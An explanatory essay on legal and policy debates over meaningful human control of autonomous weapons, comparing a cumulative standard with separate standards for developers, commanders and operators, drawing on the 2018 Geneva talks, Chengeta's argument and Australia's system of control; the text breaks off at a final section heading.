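# Human control over autonomous weapons: one combined standard or a separate standard for each actor

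## The question, the people involved and the terms

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most definitions are based on that capacity, as Sari (2026) observes. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from remotely operated drones, whose pilots pick every target. It also distinguishes them from software that only informs a human targeting decision, a distinction that the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* makes. Autonomous weapons don't have to use artificial intelligence, and some only compare a sensor reading with a stored pattern. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, and this uncertainty is what matters for control.

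Governments, campaigners and their critics broadly accept that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons. This requirement is usually called "meaningful human control", which means enough control for the weapon's use to be lawful and for someone to be held responsible for it. How much control is enough is still disputed in Geneva. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years on an international instrument. Another question is whose control counts, since many people shape what an autonomous weapon does. In 2018, the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta raised the choice between judging their combined control and holding each of them to a separate standard.

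### Who decides what

The weapons chain is everyone whose decisions shape a weapon's effects, from design to use. Developers (designers and programmers) choose the sensors, write the target profile (the characteristics the weapon uses to identify a target) and decide whether a user can stop the weapon after launch. The manufacturer builds and sells the weapon, and decides how thoroughly to test it and what to tell the buyer about its limits. State officials decide whether to acquire it, whether it passes legal review and what policy governs its use. The commander decides whether, where and under what limits to use it, and the operator activates, watches or stops it in a given attack.

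Weapons already in service show how these decisions depend on each other. Article 36 (2014), a briefing paper from a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, describes sensor-fused munitions such as the SMArt 155. The munition searches a set area for objects that match its programmed parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and fires a projectile at the first match. A programmer sets the parameters and the person who fires the munition chooses the search area, but neither can intervene after launch. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match, and when the paper appeared neither manufacturers nor the states that fielded such weapons had published which civilian objects could do so. A commander who knows the area well may therefore not know which objects the weapon would strike there, and the programmer who set the parameters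 has never seen the area.

Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, works in a similar way. It compares radar returns with a stored signature, and users can set it to start searching only at a given point or to accept targets only inside a designated box. In Afghanistan, a policy decision changed what the operator had to be able to do. The rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire, required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, and the missile's autonomous mode could not meet that requirement. Article 36 reports that this led to extra mechanisms for human oversight of the final choice of target.

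### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, imposes several duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The duty of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less harmful weapon or calling off the attack.

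Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 36 (2016), a later background paper, reads those words as referring to human beings and derives a limit on machines from them. Under Articles 51, 52 and 57 of the Protocol, an attack must have a specific military objective, the objective must offer an advantage in the circumstances at the time, and the people who plan the attack must weigh that advantage. A weapon that moved from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement would bypass these requirements, however well its software performed. The paper concedes that the law does not say how large an "attack" may be. A strike on several vehicles in a small, known area might count as one attack, but as the area widens, the commander eventually understands too little of it for a single legal judgement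 to cover everything inside.

Article 36 of the same Protocol, which shares its name with the organisation, adds a duty that applies before a weapon is used. States parties must conduct a weapons review to determine whether using a new weapon would, in some or all circumstances, break international law. The duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide upon attacks. Neither provision mentions the programmer or the manufacturer.

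Their absence matters because of the responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly or lawfully bear responsibility. Many writers call it an "accountability gap". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) warned that obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a working paper of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, Horowitz and Scharre explain how the gap arises. People develop, test, manufacture and deploy a weapon, but it malfunctions and picks a target that its human controller did not choose.

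The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) argues in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that requiring meaningful human control will not close this gap unless international criminal law changes, although some advocates expect the requirement to be enough. A trained operator may make an informed decision to deploy a well-tested and largely predictable weapon that then does something amounting to a serious violation. Investigators could name the people who were nominally in control, but on Crootof's account courts could not convict them, because conviction requires wilful action and nobody acted wilfully. She proposes a regime of "war torts", under which states would be liable and victims would receive compensation. If she is right, a person can meet a standard of control and still not be criminally liable for what the weapon does.

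### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of criticism of British policy. Ministers had assured Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered this legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that a human would set some mission parameters for every autonomous weapon, so setting parameters could not be sufficient control. It called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

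Others had already used the words "human control", including the US Department of Defense in 2012, but *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the NGO with the full phrase "meaningful human control". Its meaning was inconsistent from the start. Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), points out that the 2013 paper treats it first as something states should ensure in each attack and then as a threshold that separates permitted from prohibited weapons. The NGO explained in 2016 that "meaningful" mainly signals that the necessary form of control still needs defining. It is clearer that a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not meaningfully control the weapon.

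Several groups then tried to say what control consists of, and their lists differ in whom they address. The 2013 list from Article 36 sets three requirements. Operators and others who plan attacks need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the mission and the weapon's effects. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for its outcome. The list covers only people involved in planning or carrying out attacks. It omits developers and manufacturers, although elsewhere the paper urges the government to tell companies not to develop fully autonomous weapons.

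The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of such weapons, set a stricter standard. Its *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014) demands that a commander or operator have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and be able to react to changes since the planning stage. It also demands active cognitive participation in the attack, with time to deliberate on the target and the likely effects. This second condition names no actor, but only someone close to the attack could meet it. The last condition is a means to suspend or abort the attack rapidly, which the commander or operator would use but the developer would have to build into the weapon.

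Horowitz and Scharre made the duty on developers explicit. Two of their three components concern operators, who must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons and have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful. The third covers the design and testing of the weapon and the training of its operators, so it applies to developers, manufacturers and the armed forces as institutions. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) specified testing in a realistic operating environment but took no position on whether states should adopt the concept. A year later, Article 36 had moved in the same direction. The first item on its revised list is predictable, reliable and transparent technology, which is the developer's responsibility. The others are accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a potential for intervention,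 and accountability that extends beyond the commander to the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon.

The sharpest disagreement was over ICRAC's standard. Horowitz and Scharre objected that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that a rock cannot be called back once thrown. They argued that a definition that prohibits even the sling does not capture what is new about autonomy. Crootof added that a precision-guided munition may endanger fewer civilians than a piloted bomber, so a rule that always preferred more human control could lead to more deaths. She would make distinction, proportionality and precautions the minimum requirements for any definition. ICRAC had allowed that defensive systems that shoot down incoming shells under constant human monitoring may be acceptable. Its concern was with judgements that it believed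 could not be reduced to calculation, such as a justified decision not to fire. The catapult example is a stronger objection to ICRAC's wording than to its aim, because whoever throws a rock has already chosen the target, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose one long after the last human decision.

### Where in the chain control must sit

None of these lists specifies which decision a human must control. Crootof describes three imaginary states with different answers. State X requires informed human approval of each possible action of the weapon. State Y requires only that an operator can oversee the weapon and veto what it does. State Z considers the original programming sufficient control on its own. Z's view resembles one reported from 2014, when, according to an observer cited by Crootof, an American delegate implied that people would of course control autonomous weapons because they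 were responsible for programming them. All three states could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control and continue their different practices, with X and Y relying on the operator and Z on the developer.

Even for the people who use the weapon, it was an open question which level of decision human control should apply to. Crootof notes that one commander sets the rules of engagement, another orders a particular attack and a third person carries it out, and that each exercises a different kind of control. Horowitz and Scharre raise the same problem with the example of a squad sent into a building, where the senior officer has time to deliberate but the soldier at the door has a fraction of a second. People also differ in how well they understand the system, and UNIDIR warns that one whose behaviour its programmer can predict may surprise the commander who deploys it. Almost a decade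 after Crootof wrote, the chair of the Geneva talks was still asking whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

### Three ways to read the requirement

Suppose n actors make up the weapons chain, and let c1, c2, …, cn stand for what each contributes to control over the weapon. The requirement then has three possible readings.

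- Under the cumulative standard, control is meaningful if the combination of c1 to cn reaches a threshold T.
- Under separate standards, control is meaningful if every ci reaches its own threshold ti, which depends on that actor's role and duties.
- Under the at-least-one standard, control is meaningful if some ci is sufficient, that is, if at least one person in the chain has the required understanding and can answer for the outcome.

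An invented example shows that meeting either of the first two tests doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Suppose a developer, a commander and an operator are each scored out of ten for control. One test requires their scores to add up to at least 16, and the other requires each person to score at least 5. Scores of 9, 9 and 0 reach the required total but fail the individual minimum, because the operator contributes nothing. With scores of 5, 5 and 5, everyone reaches the minimum, but the total is only 15. The scores are only illustrative, since control has no unit that would put a programmer's foresight and a commander's knowledge of a village on one scale.

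A cumulative standard does not have to add people's contributions together. If the weakest contribution determines the total, the standard becomes a set of separate standards with the same threshold for everyone. If only the strongest contribution matters, it becomes the at-least-one standard. Anyone who defends a cumulative standard therefore needs to explain how contributions combine, and in particular whether careful design can make up for an inattentive operator.

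The early proposals do not choose between the readings. Article 36 wrote in 2016 that its key elements "cumulatively contribute" to control, but it also attached a test of sufficiency to each element and insisted that understanding of the objective, the technology and the context must come together at a point where a person can make an informed judgement. Both the statement about cumulative contribution and the tests concern elements rather than people, so neither specifies what any one actor must do. Horowitz and Scharre deny that each person needs the complete picture and hold each person accountable for their own actions, which suggests separate standards. They also want a clearly identifiable person to make the decision to deploy lethal force, which is closer to the at-least-one standard.

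## The 2018 Geneva debate and the case for a separate standard for each actor

The question of whose control counts came up in April 2018, when a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons met in Geneva for five days. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. It adopts its reports by consensus, and Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired it that year. In *Report on Activities*, a record of the meeting for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham (2018) counted 84 participating states. Nearly all the states that spoke wanted people to retain control over the use of force. But while 26 states by then supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiating any new law.

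### Egypt's question and the worry about dilution

Gill gave the delegates a slide of "touch points", the stages at which people can influence a weapon. In April there were four: research and development, testing, deployment and command, and use. By the end of the August session, the group had added political direction before development and an assessment after use. Laying out the stages this way made it hard to keep discussing human control as though one person exercised it.

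Egypt asked whether the discussion should focus first on operators, meaning the combatants who use the weapon, according to Thompson Chengeta's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, a 2018 post for the European Society of International Law. Chengeta thought the suggestion made sense because the rules on targeting are mainly about the people who bear weapons. He does not date the question, but Egypt probably asked it on 11 April, when its delegate spoke in the debate on the human element, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

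Other delegations, which Chengeta does not name, asked whether counting every actor dilutes responsibility for the use of weapons. If a developer, a manufacturer, a ministry, a commander and an operator all contribute to a single total of control, each can blame the other four when civilians die. Delegates also asked whether programming alone could provide enough control, as it does for Crootof's imaginary State Z. Under a cumulative standard it might, if the programming was good enough to reach the threshold by itself.

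Gill's written answer became firmer over the year. In the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), which covers the April meeting, he recorded some merit in looking at the touch points separately and added that accountability "could" run through all of them. In the version annexed to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), he wrote without qualification that distributing control across the touch points "does not mean a dilution of responsibility", because accountability runs through each one. Gill prepared that annex under his own responsibility, so the statement does not represent the group's consensus. In the part of the report that the group itself agreed on, the experts noted that accountability connects the touch points and that it would be useful to keep clarifying how.

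Neither version settles who is accountable at a given stage. Research and development alone involves teams who write algorithms, experts who train the software, and engineers who integrate it with the hardware. Still, people who share control do not each have to bear only part of the responsibility. When several people plan a killing together, criminal law commonly holds each of them responsible for all of it. But those people share a plan, and a programmer and an operator who have never met usually do not. The worry that responsibility will be diluted is most serious for people like these, who contribute to the same result but know little about each other.

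### Chengeta's argument

Chengeta both took part in the debate and reported on it. On 9 April he delivered ICRAC's opening statement (ICRAC 2018) and urged states to ask what the "Legally Required Level of Human Control" is at each touch point. He told them that any definition that left the responsibility gap open would be legally inadequate. In the ESIL post he asks the same question about each actor instead of each touch point.

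Chengeta had already written a 58-page article on the definition, *Defining the Emerging Notion of "Meaningful Human Control" in Weapon Systems* (2017), which a New York University law journal accepted two years before the Geneva meeting. In his 2018 post, he directly addresses the choice between a cumulative standard and a separate standard for each actor, and takes a position.

Soldiers, ethicists, philosophers and religious thinkers all have standards relevant to human control, but only some standards bind states, and he wants the binding ones to decide how much control is enough. It then matters little whether states call the control "meaningful", "sufficient" or "appropriate". South Africa, speaking for the African Group, had said much the same.

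1. The purpose of human control over weapons is to keep people responsible for the use of force.
2. Individual criminal responsibility depends on a person's intention, which lawyers call *mens rea*.
3. If a weapon can select targets, make the legal judgements and release force without human input, it is difficult or impossible to establish what its operator intended.
4. The operator must therefore have a level of control that reflects his or her intention, and this requires the weapon to depend on human input in real time.
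5. The other actors have obligations of their own, so the legally required level of control is a question to ask about each of them.
6. Human control is therefore not the sum of everyone's activities. It is a "particularised legal standard" that applies to each actor individually.

The last step depends on Chengeta's unstated premise that people cannot pool their intentions. A programmer intends the software to recognise tanks and a commander intends to hold a road, but these do not add up to an operator's intention to hit a particular vehicle. If the purpose of control is individual responsibility, a high total defeats that purpose when it hides an operator's lack of any relevant intention. This is the case against accepting scores of 9, 9 and 0 in the earlier example.

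At the same meeting, Human Rights Watch (2018) supported the link between control and responsibility, arguing that holding a person responsible for an autonomous robot's unforeseeable actions would be legally difficult and often unfair. Two years earlier, Human Rights Watch (2016) had pointed out that some legal frameworks treat control as a threshold for liability and others treat it as an obligation to prevent harm. Chengeta's argument depends on both ideas. Operators should be liable only for what they controlled, which is the threshold. A programmer's position is closer to the obligation, because someone who determines how a product behaves can prevent harm that nobody else will be able to prevent later.

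Chengeta would set the standard for operators first, because the responsibility gap mostly concerns them and because their standard "determines the responsibilities of the rest of the actors". If the law makes the operator responsible for all targeting decisions, he argues, then a programmer or roboticist has a legal responsibility not to develop a weapon that can make those decisions. In the notation introduced earlier, the law sets the operator's threshold, and every other threshold is a function of it.

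On the usual definition, a weapon whose operator makes every targeting decision is not autonomous. Noel Sharkey made this point, which he called pedantic, in a further statement by ICRAC (2018) on 11 April. Chengeta's standard for operators therefore amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons, and in his own statement he had described human control and a ban as "two sides of the same coin". His standard would exclude even an optional autonomous mode. On his view, the British restriction on Brimstone's autonomous mode in Afghanistan came too late, because the developer should never have built the mode.

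China's delegation, by contrast, told campaigners who asked that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them, Wareham reports. This position may be self-serving, but it is consistent, because a state might develop a weapon to learn how to defend against it, even if nobody may use it. Chengeta therefore needs the further premise that nobody may build a weapon that nobody may lawfully use in order to derive the programmer's duty from the operator's.

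### Does the law require human input in real time?

The fourth step is the most disputed. Chengeta asserts that the law entrusts people with legal judgements "in real time" whenever they use force, but he cites no provision that sets this timing. The duty of precautions also applies to planners, who may work long before the attack.

The appeal to intention does not establish the third step either. Criminal law looks at a person's state of mind when they acted, so someone who leaves a bomb on a timer intends the explosion even if they are asleep when it happens. The bomber usually knows what the bomb will hit, but the operator of an autonomous weapon may not. The difficulty is therefore what the operator intends, and timing matters only because circumstances change. A commander who sends a weapon into an area that contains only enemy tanks can have a fairly specific intention an hour in advance.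 Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on gives input in real time but has hardly any intention about the targets.

The American delegation rejected the premise. The United States' *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the August session, explained that US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It said this wording reflected a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting. It also described a US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft when a crash into the ground is imminent and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot is safer despite briefly having less control. The comparison is less useful for targeting, however, because pilots almost never want to hit the ground, whereas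 whether to attack depends on the circumstances. The Lieber Institute noted in 2025 that the United States still objected to a focus on "control".

Others have challenged the premise on different grounds. Hua (2019), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that with machine learning, human control may become unnecessary for compliance with humanitarian law, or even detrimental to it. A contributor to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law who helped originate the concept of meaningful human control thinks it is widely misunderstood, and that the control that matters is a set of processes and rules, not physical control over the weapon. The second objection is more awkward for Chengeta because it comes from someone who accepts that human control is necessary.

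Chengeta had some support among the delegates. Some held that nobody can simply program a machine to comply with humanitarian law, and some wanted the operator to remain able to intervene. But the text that the group agreed on is weaker. It requires human responsibility for the use of force, which "could extend to" intervention in a weapon's operation "to the extent possible or feasible". Gill's annex to the United Nations report records a view that communication links with the weapon must be maintained "even if intermittent", and an intermittent link cannot guarantee input in real time. The delegates also discussed an existing defence against rockets, artillery and mortars, which relies on automation to react quickly enough while an operator oversees it and can step in. That system would be hard to justify if the operator had to make every targeting decision, although ICRAC itself had been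 prepared to tolerate defences of this kind. Chengeta's fourth step is best understood as a proposal about how states should interpret their obligations, not as a rule they had already accepted.

### Separate standards without the real-time premise

The case for separate standards can stand without this premise, since the claims about responsibility, intention and differing obligations do not depend on it, but the content of each standard changes. According to Gill's April summary for the United Nations, the delegates considered the example of an underwater vessel, then under development, that carries a sonar, ship registry data and torpedoes. It compares the sonar signal with the registry to tell civilian ships from military ones, and if it detects a civilian ship, it withholds or diverts its torpedoes.

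Under the real-time premise, the developer's duty is simply not to build this vessel unless a person has to choose each target. Every actor has more to do if the premise is dropped. The division of duties below is an illustration that no delegation proposed.

The developer would have to establish how often the sonar mistakes a ferry for a warship, make the vessel hold its fire when the match is doubtful, and give the operator a way to call it off. State officials would have to test the vessel in waters like those where the navy intends to use it, and review whether its use would be lawful. The commander would choose the area and the hours after finding out whether the civilian traffic there appears in the registry. Gill's summary already contains a usable standard for the operator, who would have to know the weapon's characteristics, be assured that they suit the environment, and have enough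 reliable information to make a conscious decision.

These standards remain separate. A commander who sends the vessel into fishing grounds full of unregistered boats has failed to meet the commander's standard, however good the developer's sonar is. The operator has to understand what the vessel is likely to do and why that is acceptable in those waters, but does not have to select each ship.

Chengeta's derivation is strongest when the standard for operators is most demanding. Without the premise, the operator's standard still constrains the developer's but no longer determines it. A developer can check whether a design complies with "the operator makes every targeting decision." But "the operator has enough reliable information" leaves open how much error is tolerable, what the display must show and how soon a warning must arrive, and somebody has to settle these questions independently.

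### Are derived standards still separate?

Chengeta gives two accounts of where the other actors' standards come from, and they are in tension. In one place he bases the standards on each actor's "respective obligations", and in another he says the operator's standard determines them. If the second claim is strictly true, there is only one standard, applied to several actors. If the law relaxed the operator's duty, the programmer's duty would weaken too, even though nothing about programming had changed.

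Unlike a cumulative standard, these standards still apply to each actor separately. The load that occupants may place on a floor determines how strong the builder must make it, but overloading a floor and building a weak one are different violations by different people. Likewise, lawmakers may derive the programmer's threshold from the operator's duty, but whether the programmer meets that threshold depends only on the programmer's own conduct.

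Deriving every other actor's standard entirely from the operator's would also leave things out. One principle that the experts affirmed in 2018 is that states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. These concerns do not arise from an operator's targeting decisions. The duty to conduct weapons reviews has its own basis in treaty law, and Chengeta (2017) examined it separately in *Are Autonomous Weapon Systems the Subject of Article 36*. It is therefore more plausible to treat the operator's standard as a minimum for everyone else's. Chengeta comes close to this view when he calls the operator's standard a "yardstick and guideline" for what designers may build.

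Starting with the operator also affects what the standards for other actors require. Chengeta's category includes combatants, fighters and law enforcement officials, and does not distinguish the commander who orders an attack from the operator who activates the weapon. *Command Responsibility* (2021), an article in a national security law journal, starts with the commander instead. It accepts that an ambiguous term like "meaningful human control" can help diplomats reach consensus, but gives it little value as a legal obligation. Command responsibility usually makes commanders answerable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Standards based on that doctrine would depend more on knowledge and supervision than on who picks the target. The developer's main duty would then be to keep the commander informed, and an autonomous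 mode might be permissible.

### Harm between actors who each did enough

Suppose a ferry company replaces an engine, and the ferry's sound no longer matches its entry in the underwater vessel's registry. The developer tested the matching software properly. Officials update the registry every month, as the rules require, and the next update is a week away. The commander has checked the civilian traffic, the operator sees no warning, and the underwater vessel sinks the ferry. Everyone met their own standard, but none of the standards covered the week before the update. Failures between actors have also happened in practice, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A cumulative standard appears to handle the ferry case better, because an assessor who considered all the contributions together could conclude that the combined control was too weak.

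A defender of separate standards can answer that somebody's standard was too low. If an entry can be a month out of date, the commander should have to ask how old the data is, and the officials should have to answer. Many gaps close because the standards depend on one another: the operator's and commander's need for information comes first, and everyone earlier in the weapons chain has a duty to meet it.

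This defence is empty if every accident counts as proof that some standard was too low, because it is then impossible by definition for everyone to have met their standard. Some harm will remain that nobody could reasonably have been expected to prevent. The philosophical paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) proposes that collective responsibility may help with the responsibility gap. Combined with separate standards, collective responsibility could make individuals answerable for their own failures and the state or the armed forces answerable for the remaining harm, as Crootof's war torts would also do.

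Accepting this means conceding that some questions about control concern the whole chain. A purely cumulative standard would still be inadequate, because a finding that the navy's combined control was insufficient would not establish who must now update the registry more often. To prevent another sinking, the navy would have to assign that task to someone.

### Programmers and the law of targeting

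Chengeta derives a legal responsibility for programmers from a rule that applies to operators, but this inference is open to challenge. A civilian programmer who finished work on a weapon years before an attack is not clearly one of the people who planned it. Also, one person's duty does not normally oblige someone else to make a breach of it impossible. Manufacturers, for example, may sell cars that can exceed the speed limits drivers must obey.

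Sharkey answered this for ICRAC in April, and a colleague repeated the answer in August. They argued that targeting rules govern what the operator must do, while the international law on weapons governs how developers design the weapon. If a design makes sufficient control impossible, the weapon is illegal in itself, no matter who uses it or how carefully. The standard for design therefore does not depend on targeting law.

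This is a better foundation than Chengeta's derivation alone, but weapons law binds states, not individual programmers. A state that may not acquire a weapon can refuse to buy it and can prohibit companies from making it, so contracts and national legislation extend the duty to programmers. Whether a programmer could also be criminally liable is a separate question. The comparison with cars fails if Chengeta is right that operators must make every targeting decision, because a targeting function would then have no lawful uses, whereas a fast car has some. If he is wrong, the comparison holds, and a programmer may build the function as long as people can use it lawfully.

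In its August statement, ICRAC (2018) says that reviewing weapons and designing them well are necessary, but that "we should not mistake" them for a form of human control. This qualification fits poorly with Chengeta's wording. Some delegations in Geneva disagreed with ICRAC and held that people already exert control during research and development. If ICRAC is right, good design adds nothing to a total of human control, which is a further argument against the cumulative standard, and a programmer cannot, strictly speaking, meet a standard of control. The programmer's duty is then to make control possible for the commander and the operator, the only people who can exercise it.

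## Australia's system of control and the case for a cumulative standard

In March 2019, Australia argued in a working paper for the Geneva group, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that armed forces control every weapon through a long series of decisions that begins years before anyone chooses a target, and that an autonomous weapon can go through the same series. This is almost the opposite of ICRAC's view that designing a weapon well is not a way of controlling it. If ICRAC is right, most of the decisions in the series do not count as control. Australia's test is whether the decisions together provide enough control, which is close to a cumulative standard.

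The paper also had a diplomatic purpose. Australia submitted it alongside a 2018 paper on weapons reviews, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) quotes an Australian Defence Force document that describes the two papers as an attempt to show that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for current and envisaged weapons. Australia argued that there was no need for a specific ban at the time if states upheld that law. But in 2015, an Australian Senate committee had doubted that existing law and arms control agreements should be the only rules for autonomous weapons, and had recommended supporting efforts towards an international regime. Australia's opposition to a ban gives the government a reason to be generous about what it counts as control, though that doesn't make its account wrong.

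### From government policy to after-action review

Sanders (2024), a lawyer who served in the Australian Army for several decades, explains in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that an ordinary rifle already passes through most of Australia's system of control. The government directs the army to acquire a particular rifle. Testers check that it performs as expected, and lawyers confirm that this performance meets legal standards. The army ensures that the soldier can operate the rifle and knows its limits, and commanders control when and how the soldier may fire. Other people have therefore settled much of what will happen before the soldier pulls the trigger.

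The Australian system has nine stages. Ministers act first, using white papers, strategic reviews and AI strategies to guide the military on what to acquire and in what broad settings to use it. Developers design the weapon, testers evaluate and verify it, and legal reviewers decide whether it may enter service. Commanders then restrict its use through rules of engagement and targeting directives. After an operation, an evaluation feeds the results back to all the other stages. For example, if the weapon mistook a lorry for a tank, developers might change the software, and commanders might keep the weapon away from roads until the change was made.

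Autonomous weapons are harder to review legally than rifles. For a rifle, reviewers can ask how often the bullet hits its target at a given distance. For an autonomous weapon, Sanders explains, they must also decide whether the software identifies the programmed target well enough from its sensor data, and whether it can detect that something else has come within range of the blast and abort. Reviewers can't settle these questions from test results alone, because what error rate counts as lawful is a policy decision.

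The whole process may take decades, a pace poorly suited to software. Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, say that states and industry are developing military AI faster and that some systems are reportedly already in the field. A software update can turn an approved weapon into one that reviewers have not assessed. The Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* therefore proposes that reviewers advise developers from the outset, decide whether the weapon is lawful before its use in armed conflict, and keep monitoring it during the conflict.

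Britain presented a similar idea seven months before Australia, in an August 2018 paper that Reaching Critical Will lists as *Human Machine Touchpoints*. The paper's subtitle describes a British perspective on human control over weapon development and targeting. Campaigners for a ban, as well as governments opposed to one, supported mapping control this way. Before the April meeting that year, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) had asked states to identify the "touchpoints" through which people could exercise the necessary control.

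In 2023 the United Kingdom told the Geneva group that it builds in accountability from the first concept, through development, legal assessment and acceptance into service, to the decision to deploy a weapon under rules of engagement. These stages are similar to Australia's. It added that the level of human involvement will vary but that the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes is "essential". This could set a minimum of human judgement that good design cannot replace. It could also mean only that somebody must judge the likely outcomes in advance, which a commander could do before launch.

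### How the stages combine

The Australian system suggests a better rule for combining people's contributions than adding up scores. Sanders describes the controls as nested, so each operates within limits set by others. Her example is proportionality, where the value of a strike depends on the military situation, the time and the place. If a weapon cannot assess these factors adequately, a restriction during programming or deployment can prevent anyone from using it for strikes that depend on them.

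Sets make this more precise. Let Ui be all the uses of the weapon that stage i permits, and let L be all the lawful uses. The weapon may then be used only in ways that every stage permits, which is the overlap of all these sets:

U = U1 ∩ U2 ∩ … ∩ Un

On this reading, control is sufficient if U lies entirely within L. None of the individual sets has to.

Under a cumulative standard, the test applies to all the restrictions combined, so nobody has to guarantee lawfulness alone. The underwater vessel from the Geneva discussions can serve as an example, with some invented restrictions. Its developers make it hold fire when a sonar match is doubtful. Legal reviewers approve it only for waters without unregistered fishing boats, and the commander confines it to a naval exclusion zone for twelve hours. Each restriction alone would still permit some unlawful attacks. An attack in the zone could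 hit an unregistered boat if the reviewers had imposed no limit, and an attack in the approved waters could hit a ferry if the software fired on doubtful matches. Together, the restrictions may leave only lawful uses.

It also shows when one person's good work can compensate for another's mistake. A strict legal review makes up for careless programming only if it excludes the uses that the programmers got wrong. Approving the vessel only for deep water does not stop its software from mistaking hospital ships for warships, since hospital ships also sail in deep water. An assessor who simply added up scores would give the review credit for being strict even though the error remained.

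### Why nobody can ensure lawful use alone

The case for judging the whole chain starts from the limits of what each person can know. As with the SMArt 155, the developer may not know the area and the commander may not know the software. An operator sees only what the developer chose to display, perhaps for a few seconds. None of them could meet a standard that required them to ensure lawful use alone.

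Early decisions may also protect civilians better than a last-second veto. To stop a mistaken attack, the operator has to notice the error, understand it and act before impact. If the developer has made the weapon unable to fire outside a defined area, that limit applies in every attack, however alert the operator is. The operator's veto also depends on earlier work, because someone has to build in a warning and a working way to call the weapon off.

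The view that control consists of processes and rules, put forward at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, fits Australia's system of control, but those processes can include the attack itself. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes 2016), an Article 36 background paper that drew on joint work with the scholar Heather Roff, includes technology and accountability among the elements of control and also calls for human judgement over individual attacks. Design can therefore count as part of control without replacing the other elements.

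In April 2019, the Canberra Working Group, an independent group of scholars and practitioners, met in Canberra and began drafting its *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems). The group held that machines "can only function in accordance with their programming", so people cannot delegate legal or moral responsibility to them. If software only carries out human decisions, a programmer's choice of target profile is part of the decision about what to attack, even if the attack comes years later.

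This argument is convincing when a programmer has written the rule that the weapon follows, such as firing at engines above a certain temperature. It is less convincing for machine learning, where developers choose the training data and the tests, and the software derives its own way of telling a tank from a lorry. If the software mistakes a lorry for a tank, nobody decided that that lorry should count as a tank, even though human decisions produced the software. The developers did decide how much testing was enough, and a standard for the whole chain can assess that decision.

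A list of all the human decisions that matter would be long. Devitt and Copeland describe a method that Australian defence scientists developed from a 2019 workshop with 104 participants from 45 organisations. The method, which is not government policy, covers who is responsible for an AI system, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully and how they record its actions. A standard confined to the attack would miss the developer's decisions about records. Unless the developer makes the weapon keep a log, investigators may never learn why it fired, and the after-action review will provide little information for the earlier stages.

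Judging only the last person in the chain can also be unfair. Devitt and Copeland discuss Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system. This could easily happen to an operator who had four seconds to overrule a display that showed a wrong result with high confidence. A cumulative standard would direct investigators to the people who designed the display and decided that four seconds was enough.

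### Mistakes that pass through several stages

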